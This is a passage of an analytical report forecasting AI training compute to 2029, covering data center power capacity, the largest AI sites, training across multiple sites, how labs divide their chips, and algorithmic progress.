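| Announced | A press release or a place in a connection queue | 0% | 10% |
| Permitted | Permits, plus a firm source of power | 0% | 33% |
| Under construction | Foundations or buildings in satellite images | 60% | 90% |
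| Energized | Power flowing to finished buildings | 100% | 100% |

The 60 percent is a compromise between Gerstner's 25 GW, which is about 40 percent of the 60 GW under construction, and SemiAnalysis's forecasts, which are 70 to 80 percent of it. Nearly all of those sites should be open by the end of 2029, since even slow projects have taken about 3.6 years from the start of construction. The weight for permitted projects is the least certain. It uses the one-third from Bloomberg's count of campuses planned for 2026, the closest available comparison.

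Suppose a company advertises 19 GW, of which 2 GW is energized, 3 GW is under construction, 4 GW has permits and a power supply, and 10 GW is only announced. Under the rule, its projected capacity is 3.8 GW at the end of 2027 and 7 GW at the end of 2029. A signed turbine order with a delivery date, or transformers already on site, would justify a higher weight. Capacity that has a permit but no power supply should count as only announced.

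### Local opposition and moratoria

Residents near data centers object to their noise, water use, turbine pollution and possible effect on electricity bills. In the second quarter of 2025, according to figures cited by the IEA, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion. If that sum includes computing equipment, it corresponds to about 2 GW, or 8 to 10 GW a year at the same rate.

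In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new data centers above 20 MW. New York State imposed its own moratorium on new data centers that July. The cluster that trained GPT-4 drew about 20 MW, so the federal proposal would block every new site large enough to be useful to a frontier developer.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that moratoria have less effect than people think. This is probably right for the next two years. Sites that will open in 2027 are already under construction, and a developer refused in one state can go to another. The IEA counted at least 37 states with tax incentives for data centers in late 2025. Three of the sites that SemiAnalysis credits with producing the latest frontier models are in Texas, Indiana and Georgia, where New York's rule does not apply.

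The argument is weaker for 2029. A project that has to move loses its place in the local connection queue, which can delay it longer than the permit dispute itself. Delays in 2026 and 2027 therefore affect the projects that would have opened in 2029. If many states followed New York, or Congress passed a moratorium, the weights for announced and permitted projects would have to fall sharply, while those for sites under construction might change little.

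### National and world forecasts for 2030

EPRI estimates that AI data centers had about 10 GW of capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. It projects more than 100 GW worldwide and more than 50 GW in the United States by 2030. One of its methods starts from the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips, which has grown 2.3x a year. Dividing that by yearly efficiency gains of 1.4x gives power growth of 1.64x a year, which would raise capacity from 10 GW to about 120 GW in five years. Another method assumes that chip production grows 70 percent a year, the fastest plausible rate, and gives 140 GW.

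The IEA expects much slower growth. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple. The IEA's full analysis puts those sites at about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average draw of 53 GW, which would require 66 to 88 GW of capacity if sites use 60 to 80 percent of it.

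The IEA and EPRI forecasts for 2030 are closer than their growth rates suggest because they start from different estimates for 2025. The IEA's figures imply 22 to 30 GW of AI-focused capacity that year, more than twice EPRI's estimate, probably because the IEA counts everything at those sites. But the compute trend depends on the growth rate. The IEA forecasts a tripling in five years, or 1.25x a year. With efficiency gains of 1.33x to 1.52x a year, that would let the world's AI computing grow 1.7x to 1.9x a year. EPRI's rates would allow about 2.2x to 2.6x. Sales of AI computing capacity are now growing 2.5x a year, and the power supply could match that in EPRI's forecast but not in the IEA's.

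Construction seems to be running ahead of the IEA's central case. If 50 GW of data centers opened in 2027 and ran at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would use 260 to 350 terawatt-hours a year, more than half the increase the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030. The IEA published that projection in April 2026 and kept it close to its 2025 version despite booming investment, because it expected equipment shortages to limit growth. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that by November the IEA was tracking 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Much of that capacity is only planned, so the weights above apply to it too.

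In the pessimistic case, Horton accepts EPRI's figure of 50 GW as what AI companies will want in the United States in 2030, but doubts that the grid can deliver it. At the same growth rate, demand would reach 500 GW by 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton argues that companies would have to start investing far more in power equipment now to keep scaling into the 2030s, and that otherwise AI progress will slow without anyone deciding that it should. Amir (2026) reports in *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* that the research firm Gartner has also warned that access to power, rather than chips, may limit AI by 2030.

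This case is more convincing for the 2030s than for 2029. A fivefold or tenfold increase from 50 GW would require more new power plants and transmission lines than anyone has ordered. Through 2029, much of the supply will come from projects whose developers joined the queues before the worst of the shortage.

### Whether a shortage would reach the largest runs

In a pessimistic case, the United States would have only 25 GW of AI capacity by 2030, half of what EPRI projects. The largest run on a 4x trend would need 2 to 8 GW. One developer could assemble 2 GW, roughly 10 percent of the national total, without much difficulty, but 8 GW would be nearly a third. In 2028, the largest run would need only 0.8 to 2.2 GW in most of the cases above, so even a severe national shortfall would leave enough power.

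The shortage would probably affect other users first. The leading companies have signed long leases and hold early places in the queues, and they can pay high prices because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. They can also switch a site that already has power from serving customers to training, or rent one from a weaker rival, as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus 1. Smaller developers and cloud customers have fewer options. The largest runs also need little new supply compared with the whole industry. For example, the IEA expects on-site gas to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data center capacity to 2030, but worldwide it could support 9 to 20 GW of demand, enough for at least one run on the 4x trend at the end of 2029.

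A shortage would affect the largest runs indirectly, by limiting the power a developer has for all its work. As with chips, if the largest run's share stays fixed, the developer's total power must grow as fast as the run's. That means growth of 3x a year, assuming 100-day runs and efficiency gains of 1.33x a year. National capacity grows only 1.6x to 1.7x a year even in EPRI's forecast. A developer short of power could keep its largest run on trend for a while by cutting experiments or serving fewer customers, but each further year would require a deeper cut. It would also need the run's power at a single site, or at several sites with connections fast enough to train one model together.

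## The largest sites and training across several of them

A company with gigawatts of computing spread over ten states can use all of it to train one model only if the sites can exchange data fast enough. The largest possible training run therefore depends on how much computing fits on one site and how well training can be split across several.

### The single-site record

The largest AI data center in August 2024 was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. xAI's Colossus 1 passed it within weeks. New Carlisle (built by Amazon for Anthropic), Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have all held the record since. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the record holders and found that the record doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year. The fit uses only ten observations. When Epoch varied them within their margins of error, annual growth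 ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x.

The record for electric power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months (2.3x a year) according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore improved about 1.4x a year.

In the June forecast, no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. When the forecast was made, Colossus 2 was about to take the record with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The forecast had the record returning to trend around the start of 2028, when QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa would have 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million, but both figures are below the fitted line, which reaches about 5.3 million by then.

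The next table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates of what is running and its most recent projection for each site. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI.

| Site | Users | Running now (H100-equivalents, IT power) | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.48 million, 1,246 MW | 1.82 million, 1,531 MW in February 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1.02 million, 824 MW | At its planned size |
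| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 0.82 million, 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 0.77 million, 676 MW | 1.0 million (forecast for October 2026) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.77 million, 636 MW | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.45 million, 369 MW | 4.53 million, 2,263 MW in May 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Possibly Meta | None | 2.25 million, 1,133 MW in November 2027 |
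| Goodnight, Texas | Possibly Google DeepMind | None as of July | 2.01 million, 1,006 MW in late 2027 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | None | 2.84 million, 1,117 MW at the end of 2028; 5.24 million, 2,064 MW a year later |

The power figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives them an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, so the ranking of sites with similar figures is unreliable.

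Colossus 2 has grown faster than the June forecast and is now almost exactly on the trend line, but the sites that were supposed to follow it look worse. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that on October 30 Epoch cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents, mostly because it now expects 197,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there instead of 325,000. The first buildings are also late. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* describes cars and trucks parked beside three finished-looking buildings in late October, which suggests workers were still testing the equipment.

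Hyperion's schedule has slipped further. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, ties the site's opening to gas turbines that the local utility expects to have running by the end of 2028, with another plant following in 2029. The delay greatly weakens what had been one of the better examples of a company building faster than forecasters thought possible.

Microsoft, by contrast, has redesigned the second part of Fairwater Wisconsin to hold nine buildings, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4.5 million H100-equivalents there by May 2028. The date assumes that the nine buildings take an average two years from the grading work seen in May 2026.

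On these figures, the largest site at the end of 2027 would have 2.25 million H100-equivalents, less than half what the trend implies. Fairwater Wisconsin would only partly close the gap in mid-2028. The return to trend that Epoch forecast in June now looks unlikely before the second half of 2028, unless a site gets more Rubin chips than Epoch expects or a company finishes a site early.

### What one site can train

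Slower growth in the size of the largest site doesn't immediately slow training, because the largest sites already have far more compute than the largest known run needs. A run of that size, 5×10^26 FLOP, needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days in BF16, which is a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today. The table increases that run's compute 4x a year and compares it with the largest site that should be operating when the run starts, about 100 days before the end of the year.

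| Run ending in December | Compute (FLOP) | H100s needed in BF16 | H100s needed in FP8 | Largest site at the start (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2×10^27 | 0.6 million | 0.3 million | 1.8 million |
| 2028 | 8×10^27 | 2.3 million | 1.2 million | 4.5 million |
| 2029 | 3.2×10^28 | 9.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.5 million |

Rubin chips are relatively slow in BF16, so the 2028 BF16 run fits less easily than it seems to. If most of Fairwater Wisconsin's later chips are Rubins, the site could do only as much BF16 training as about 2.5 million H100s. By the end of 2029, an FP8 run would take the entire site, and a BF16 run would need almost four sites like it. Doubling the length of either run would halve the computing capacity it needs, though developers have reasons to avoid very long runs. A company could still open a larger site by mid-2029 if it broke ground in the next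 few months and already had the power.

A single training run is also unlikely to get a whole site. Three companies use Colossus 2, for example. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. Planned capacity can also move to another company. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch now lists that expansion under Microsoft.

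### How several sites train one model

Training is a long series of updates. In each one, the chips process a batch of tokens and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. They then adjust the parameters and start on the next batch.

A developer can train a model across several sites using data parallelism, which puts a full copy of the model at each site and divides every batch among them. Each site calculates a gradient from its share, then the sites exchange and combine their gradients and all make the same update. Chips within a site also divide the work in other ways, some of which require them to exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications. Those methods are impractical over long distances, but data parallelism needs only one exchange per update.

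The gradient exchange is large because a gradient contains a number for every parameter. Training a model with 16 trillion parameters, all active, on 320 trillion tokens would take 3.1×10^28 FLOP by the usual formula, about the size of the on-trend run for the end of 2029. If two sites 1,000 km apart shared the work equally, each would have to send the other 128 trillion bits after every batch, at 8 bits per parameter. Over a link of 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps), the capacity of a single large network switch, this would take 2.5 seconds, while light takes only 5 milliseconds to travel that distance through fiber.

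Whether 2.5 seconds is a problem depends on the batch size. In a 2024 calculation, Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored maximum for GPT-4. More recent work by Bergsma and colleagues suggests that the largest useful batch grows roughly with the square root of the dataset size, which would allow batches of about 440 million tokens here.

| | 60 million tokens per batch | 440 million tokens per batch |
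|---|---|---|
| Updates in the run | 5.3 million | 730,000 |
| Time per update in a 100-day run | 1.6 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Exchange over one 51.2 Tbps link | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Link needed to keep the exchange under 5% of that time | 1,700 Tbps | 220 Tbps |

With the smaller batch, the sites would spend more time exchanging gradients than calculating them. The larger batch would require about as much bandwidth as MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbps. Developers can also reduce the delay by starting to send the gradient before they finish calculating it.

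Mixture-of-experts models make the exchange harder because the sites have to send gradients for all the parameters, while compute depends only on the active ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a demanding case, a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active. The run takes 5×10^28 FLOP and 10 GW, and the power comes from 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of fiber connects the sites.

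The links in this design carry 6,000 Tbps, 30 times as much as MAREA. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process and each exchange about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than on a single site. The network would cost around $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fiber and the rest for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, even excluding chips.

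So companies can buy enough bandwidth for a sum that is small by the standards of these projects. The other drawbacks of combining sites are harder to estimate. A failed link can interrupt the whole run, the software is more complicated, and the fiber needs permits in every state it crosses. A new training method might also need more communication than the network can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for, and to combine sites mainly for runs above 10 GW. Companies probably do prefer this, but the delays at Cedar Rapids and Hyperion could make some of them combine sites earlier.

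### Exchanging less often

Sites can also reduce traffic by making many updates on their own between exchanges. If the two sites in the example exchanged their accumulated changes only once every 100 updates, a single 51.2 Tbps link would be busy for 2.5 of every 162 seconds, even with the smaller batch. However, the copies could drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same compute.

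*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two uses for methods like this. Large companies could train across scattered clusters, and volunteers could train models together over the internet without central control. Volunteer training is much further from the frontier. Home connections upload at around 60 million bits per second, so sending a single gradient from the example would take 25 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such projects are growing about 20x a year but are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade, so only the first use matters for a projection to 2029.

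### The latency limit

Adding chips and bandwidth can't shorten an update indefinitely, because each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. The chips that share a layer must exchange results, and each exchange takes some minimum time no matter how little data it contains.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* turns this into a limit on the number of parameters N:

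N ≤ (T × B) / (80 × L × t)

T is the length of the run, B the number of tokens per batch, L the number of layers and t the delay of one exchange. The 80 is the product of 20 training tokens per parameter and four exchanges per layer. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for at most about 1.8 billion updates. If each uses 4 million tokens, as GPT-3's did, the largest model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2×10^31 FLOP to train. Growth of 4x a year from 5×10^26 FLOP would not reach that level until 2034.

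Training becomes inefficient well before that. As a developer divides each batch among more chips, each chip gets smaller pieces of work and spends more time moving data. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this makes utilization drop at about 2×10^28 FLOP for a three-month run, which the 4x trend would pass around August 2029.

Larger batches would push this point further away because they give each chip more work per update. But each update relies on a gradient estimated from a sample of text, and beyond the critical batch size, additional tokens hardly improve the estimate. The developer then wastes most of the compute used to process them.

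The outlook for utilization depends on how fast the critical batch size grows with the model and its data. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it grows with nearly the square root of the dataset, and Epoch AI calculated that utilization would then drop at about 3×10^30 FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues later found a similar result. These are extrapolations, since DeepSeek-V3, one of the few large models with a published batch size, used at most 63 million tokens per batch. Still, because the two studies agree, it is reasonable to hold utilization constant in a projection to 2029.

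Distance between sites adds little to the difficulty of training across them. For an 11,000 km loop of fiber around the United States, Epoch AI calculated that each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still fit 240 million updates, enough for 6×10^31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute. Because each attempt is independent, a site can generate thousands without contacting any other site, then send back only the text and the scores.

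A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, while one gradient in the example above takes up 16,000 gigabytes. The site that trains the model still has to send out new parameters from time to time, but this would take about two minutes over a link of just 1 Tbps, and the other sites could keep working with the previous version in the meantime. Their attempts would then come from a slightly outdated model, which can make training less effective if the delay gets too long.

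Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10 GW run to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, and treats its all-pretraining design as a worst case. As reinforcement learning and synthetic data take up a larger share of training, the size of the largest site limits total training compute less, though it still limits the pretraining of a new base model.

### What developers have done and what they plan

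Google and OpenAI have both trained models across more than one cluster. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism between nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. That model has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the one in the two-site example, so its gradients are far smaller. According to Epoch AI, developers have joined separate campuses into one cluster only below frontier scale.

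Microsoft has the most explicit plans for training across several sites. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes its Fairwater sites as parts of one "AI superfactory" in which a network of sites trains a single model. Microsoft says it is spreading training across sites because of the availability of land and power. It has dedicated 120,000 miles of fiber to the network, some new and some repurposed. Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said that training has to spread across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

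This was only a plan. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, but by Epoch AI's account the first Wisconsin building didn't start operating until April 2026. Since then, Microsoft could have trained a model across both sites, which are roughly as far apart as those in Nvidia's test, but neither it nor OpenAI has announced such a run. The two sites together have 1.2 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 alone, so combining them doesn't yet allow a larger run than Colossus 2 would.

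Google may find it easier to start by training across campuses in the same region. Distances under 100 km add less than a millisecond of delay each way. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* points to Google's clusters of campuses around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio. In Epoch's June data, Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln and nearby Council Bluffs add up to about 510,000 H100-equivalents.

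By the time a run ending in December 2029 has to start, Microsoft's two Fairwater sites should together have about 5.3 million H100-equivalents. Meta would have 5.9 million at Hyperion, Prometheus and Cedar Rapids, if Cedar Rapids is Meta's. Either group of sites could support the on-trend run in FP8 with some capacity left over, but neither could complete it in BF16 within 100 days.

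## How much of a company's computing one training run gets

Even a group of sites with five million H100-equivalents could complete the on-trend run for 2029 only if a developer gave most of those chips to one model for 100 days. The same chips could serve customers or run experiments, so the size of the largest run depends on what the company chooses as well as on what it has:

chips in the largest run = working AI chips in the world × the company's share of them × the run's share of the company's chips

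For training compute to grow 4x a year without longer runs, the growth factors of the three terms on the right must multiply to 4.

### What the leading developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column compares each estimate with 145,000 H100s, the number needed to complete a training run the size of the largest known (5×10^26 FLOP) in 100 days.

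| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share needed for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 12% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 15% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 24% |

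The largest known training run, Grok 4, came from xAI, the company with the fewest chips, so total capacity has been a poor guide to run size. Grok 4 used an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would have taken 51 days on 200,000 H100s, about the number xAI had in early 2025.

OpenAI's estimate is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its power capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converted this capacity into chips, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives nearly the same total. Anthropic's estimate rests mainly on a 1.4 GW figure from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI may have been biased about a competitor, but the figure fits what outsiders can see of the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, which alone had about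 470,000 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 22 percent of the world's working AI chips if installation takes one quarter, and 30 percent if it takes two.

All of these companies are still expanding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast is "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year. If chips also do 1.4x as much per watt each year, OpenAI's computing would grow about 3.5x a year, to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. That would be slightly slower than the fourfold yearly growth of 2024 and 2025.

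Part of that growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which has to end once the leading companies have most of what they can get. With supply growing 2.5x a year, OpenAI and Anthropic could reach that point in late 2028.

The share of a company's chips that one training run uses has more room to rise. If OpenAI quadrupled its computing again in 2026, as Epoch expected, it now has about 7 million H100-equivalents, and a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take only 2 percent of them for 100 days. If OpenAI's share of the world's chips then stopped rising and supply grew 2.5x a year, the run's share would have to grow 1.6x a year to keep training compute growing fourfold a year, reaching 8 percent after three years. A company can choose to do that, but it leaves fewer of its chips for other work.

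### Where the computing goes

Outsiders know little about how companies divide their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of their compute goes to serving customers, checking for misuse, research that makes models more capable, and other research, and how much sits idle. Even this would leave the size of the largest run unclear, because final training runs and experiments would fall into the same category.

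The available figures suggest that the final training runs behind released models get a small part of a company's computing. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about equally between serving customers and R&D, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch estimates that most of the 2024 R&D computing went to research and experiments rather than final runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. If that also held in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs together used less than a quarter of its computing, and the largest run used less than that.

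Anthropic spends a larger share of its computing budget on research. In the first half of 2026, R&D took most of the company's computing bill and serving customers took less than a third, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing for AI R&D in one week of July. Summaries disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D computing that went to AI-driven research. A Korean summary, Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, describes it as safety's share within AI-led research. Under either reading, the figure doesn't help separate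 final runs from experiments.

Reinforcement learning makes the categories harder to apply, because chips do the same work when a model attempts tasks during training as when it answers a customer. Dean and Larsen class these attempts as internal inference, but someone adding up training compute for a regulator would normally count them as training.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed breakdown. Its shares are for a hypothetical leading company, and it describes them as "a best guess not an informed forecast".

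| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the scenario, AI systems take over much of the research during 2027. They produce more ideas than the company can test, so experiments get the largest share of its computing. Epoch's estimate suggests that experiments already took most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, while Dean put their share that year at 4 percent of the total. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Dean might count a large run that never led to a product as training, and Epoch might count it as research.

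Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch's estimates for OpenAI imply about 0.9 million. But Dean also expected a run of 4×10^27 FLOP to finish in February 2026, which is eight times the largest known run, and one of 2×10^28 in March 2027, which is 13 times Nesov's guess for the pretraining run Anthropic has delayed to January. Unless companies are hiding very large runs, Dean was nearly right about total computing but greatly overestimated the share one run would get. That is a good reason not to project run sizes from capacity alone.

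### Competition from customers

Chips used in a training run can't serve customers, who want more computing than companies can supply. Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely causes of this year's chip shortage and the rise in rental prices. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Computing that grows 4x a year grows only 1.4x in a quarter, so Anthropic must have charged more, used its chips more efficiently or moved some of them from other work.

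Yet R&D still took most of Anthropic's computing in those six months. So a surge in demand doesn't necessarily leave little computing for research, at least while investors are willing to pay for growth. At OpenAI, however, serving took a larger share of computing in 2025 than in 2024. Its R&D computing therefore grew more slowly than its total, and a projection that applied the total's growth rate to training would have been too high.

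Some serving capacity isn't available for training. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI probably can't redirect to research. Epoch estimates that this takes up to 25 percent as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet.

Both companies can ease the conflict by renting more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's is growing 3x, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

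### Would a developer want a run of 10^28 FLOP?

The next table shows the largest run OpenAI could complete in 100 days, in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, if it gave the run a fixed share of its chips. The table assumes fourfold growth in 2026 and 12 GW at the end of 2027.

| Share given to one run | End of 2025 (1.7 million H100-equivalents) | End of 2026 (7 million) | End of 2027 (20 million) |
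|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3×10^26 | 1.2×10^27 | 3.5×10^27 |
| 10% | 6×10^26 | 2.4×10^27 | 7×10^27 |
| 20% | 1.2×10^27 | 4.8×10^27 | 1.4×10^28 |

Training in FP8 would double these figures. The BF16 figures for 2027 are somewhat too high if many of the new chips are Rubins. In FP8, OpenAI could start a run of 10^28 FLOP at the beginning of 2028 with about 7 percent of its chips, or 15 percent if it built only half of what it plans. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from 5×10^26 FLOP, it won't reach 10^28 until early 2029. A shortage of chips therefore shouldn't prevent such a run, though it's harder to say whether the run would be the best use of them.

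The computing for one run of 10^28 FLOP would be enough for 100 runs of 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26. A very large model also takes a lot of computing to serve. Nesov's revised guess is that the Opus 4 models were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a pretraining run of 10^28 FLOP would produce a model with 5.3 trillion active parameters, about 12 times Nesov's figure for the Opus 4 models. Each token would then take about 12 times as much arithmetic. A company that already can't meet demand would have trouble selling such a model widely.

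Training a smaller model on more data would avoid that cost. But using 10^28 FLOP to train a model with 450 billion active parameters would take 3,700 trillion tokens, and the indexed web has about 500 trillion.

A developer can make a large model profitable even if few customers use it directly. It can train smaller models on the large model's outputs, and it can build several releases on the same base, so that one big run replaces several medium ones. Dean expected very large training runs alongside smaller deployed models, with the most capable model shrinking from about 10 trillion to 2 trillion active parameters during 2027.

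A developer could also reach 10^28 FLOP mostly through reinforcement learning. In Dean's breakdown for late 2027, the company has 15 million H100-equivalents and uses 3 million of them for training, enough for 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Only 5 percent of those, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, go to pretraining, hardly more than the largest known run needs. Later stages use the rest. Reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily produce a model that costs more per token.

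Training compute therefore seems more likely than not to reach 10^28 FLOP by 2029, counting all stages of training. A pretraining run of that size is harder to justify, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much developers can gain from better algorithms instead.

### Better algorithms as a substitute

According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress here means improvement in any part of how a model is trained, including its design, its data and the way it learns from that data. A training method that reaches the same result with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

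Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many benchmarks on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never been run on the same tests. They then worked out how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP today would take 1.7×10^27 in a year and 2.8×10^26 in two.

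If compute grows 4x a year alongside the sixfold gain from algorithms, the combined gain is 24-fold, and algorithms account for 56 percent of it on a log scale. For a company whose runs grew only 2x a year, algorithms would account for 72 percent. Kaplan's view is therefore consistent with the sixfold estimate. Anthropic's disclosure suggests the estimate could even be too low. If outsiders overestimated the compute used to train recent Claude models, those models got more out of each FLOP than the data showed.

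Other estimates vary widely. Earlier work covering 2012 to 2023 found efficiency gains of about 3x a year from pretraining alone. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* found gains of 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, including later stages of training. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the essay objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result. If a developer uses more compute than necessary to reach a new level, the next model to match it looks like an enormous advance in efficiency. The commenter expects that leaving those two models out would bring the estimate back near the earlier ones.

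The higher figures may still describe how quickly competitors catch up, which matters to anyone considering a run of 10^28 FLOP because the resulting lead may be short. Even at 6x a year, a competitor could match the model a year later with a sixth of the compute.

However, compute and algorithms aren't simple substitutes, because many algorithms help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a larger advantage over older designs in big models than in small ones. The Chinchilla finding about how to divide compute between parameters and data saves more compute the further a run would otherwise have been from the best ratio. Researchers measured the sixfold rate while training runs were growing quickly, so some of those gains would probably disappear if runs stopped growing.

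Developers also need chips to find better algorithms. They have to test each idea, often at several model sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with algorithms having mattered more for recent progress. His remark is evidence that Anthropic will want as many chips as it can get, but not that it will use them all in one run.

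AI agents that do research could raise the demand for experiments further. Park reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, and about 30,000 agents were active at once on one internal platform. If agents make research labor cheap, computing for experiments becomes the scarce input, as in Dean's scenario. The largest training run could then fall behind the 4x trend even while the company's total computing kept up.

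### What slower growth would mean for capability

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI agents. They use METR's time horizon, the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Both time horizons and compute have grown exponentially since 2019.

In the study's model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, given this model and the steady past growth of both. Slower compute growth therefore slows growth in the time horizon in two ways, by making training runs smaller and by delaying the discovery of better methods.

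The proportion applies to growth on a log scale. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, roughly METR's original estimate, while compute grows 4.8x a year. The next table shows what would happen if compute growth fell.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the time horizon | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8x | 7 months | 23 months |
| 4x | 8 months | 26 months |
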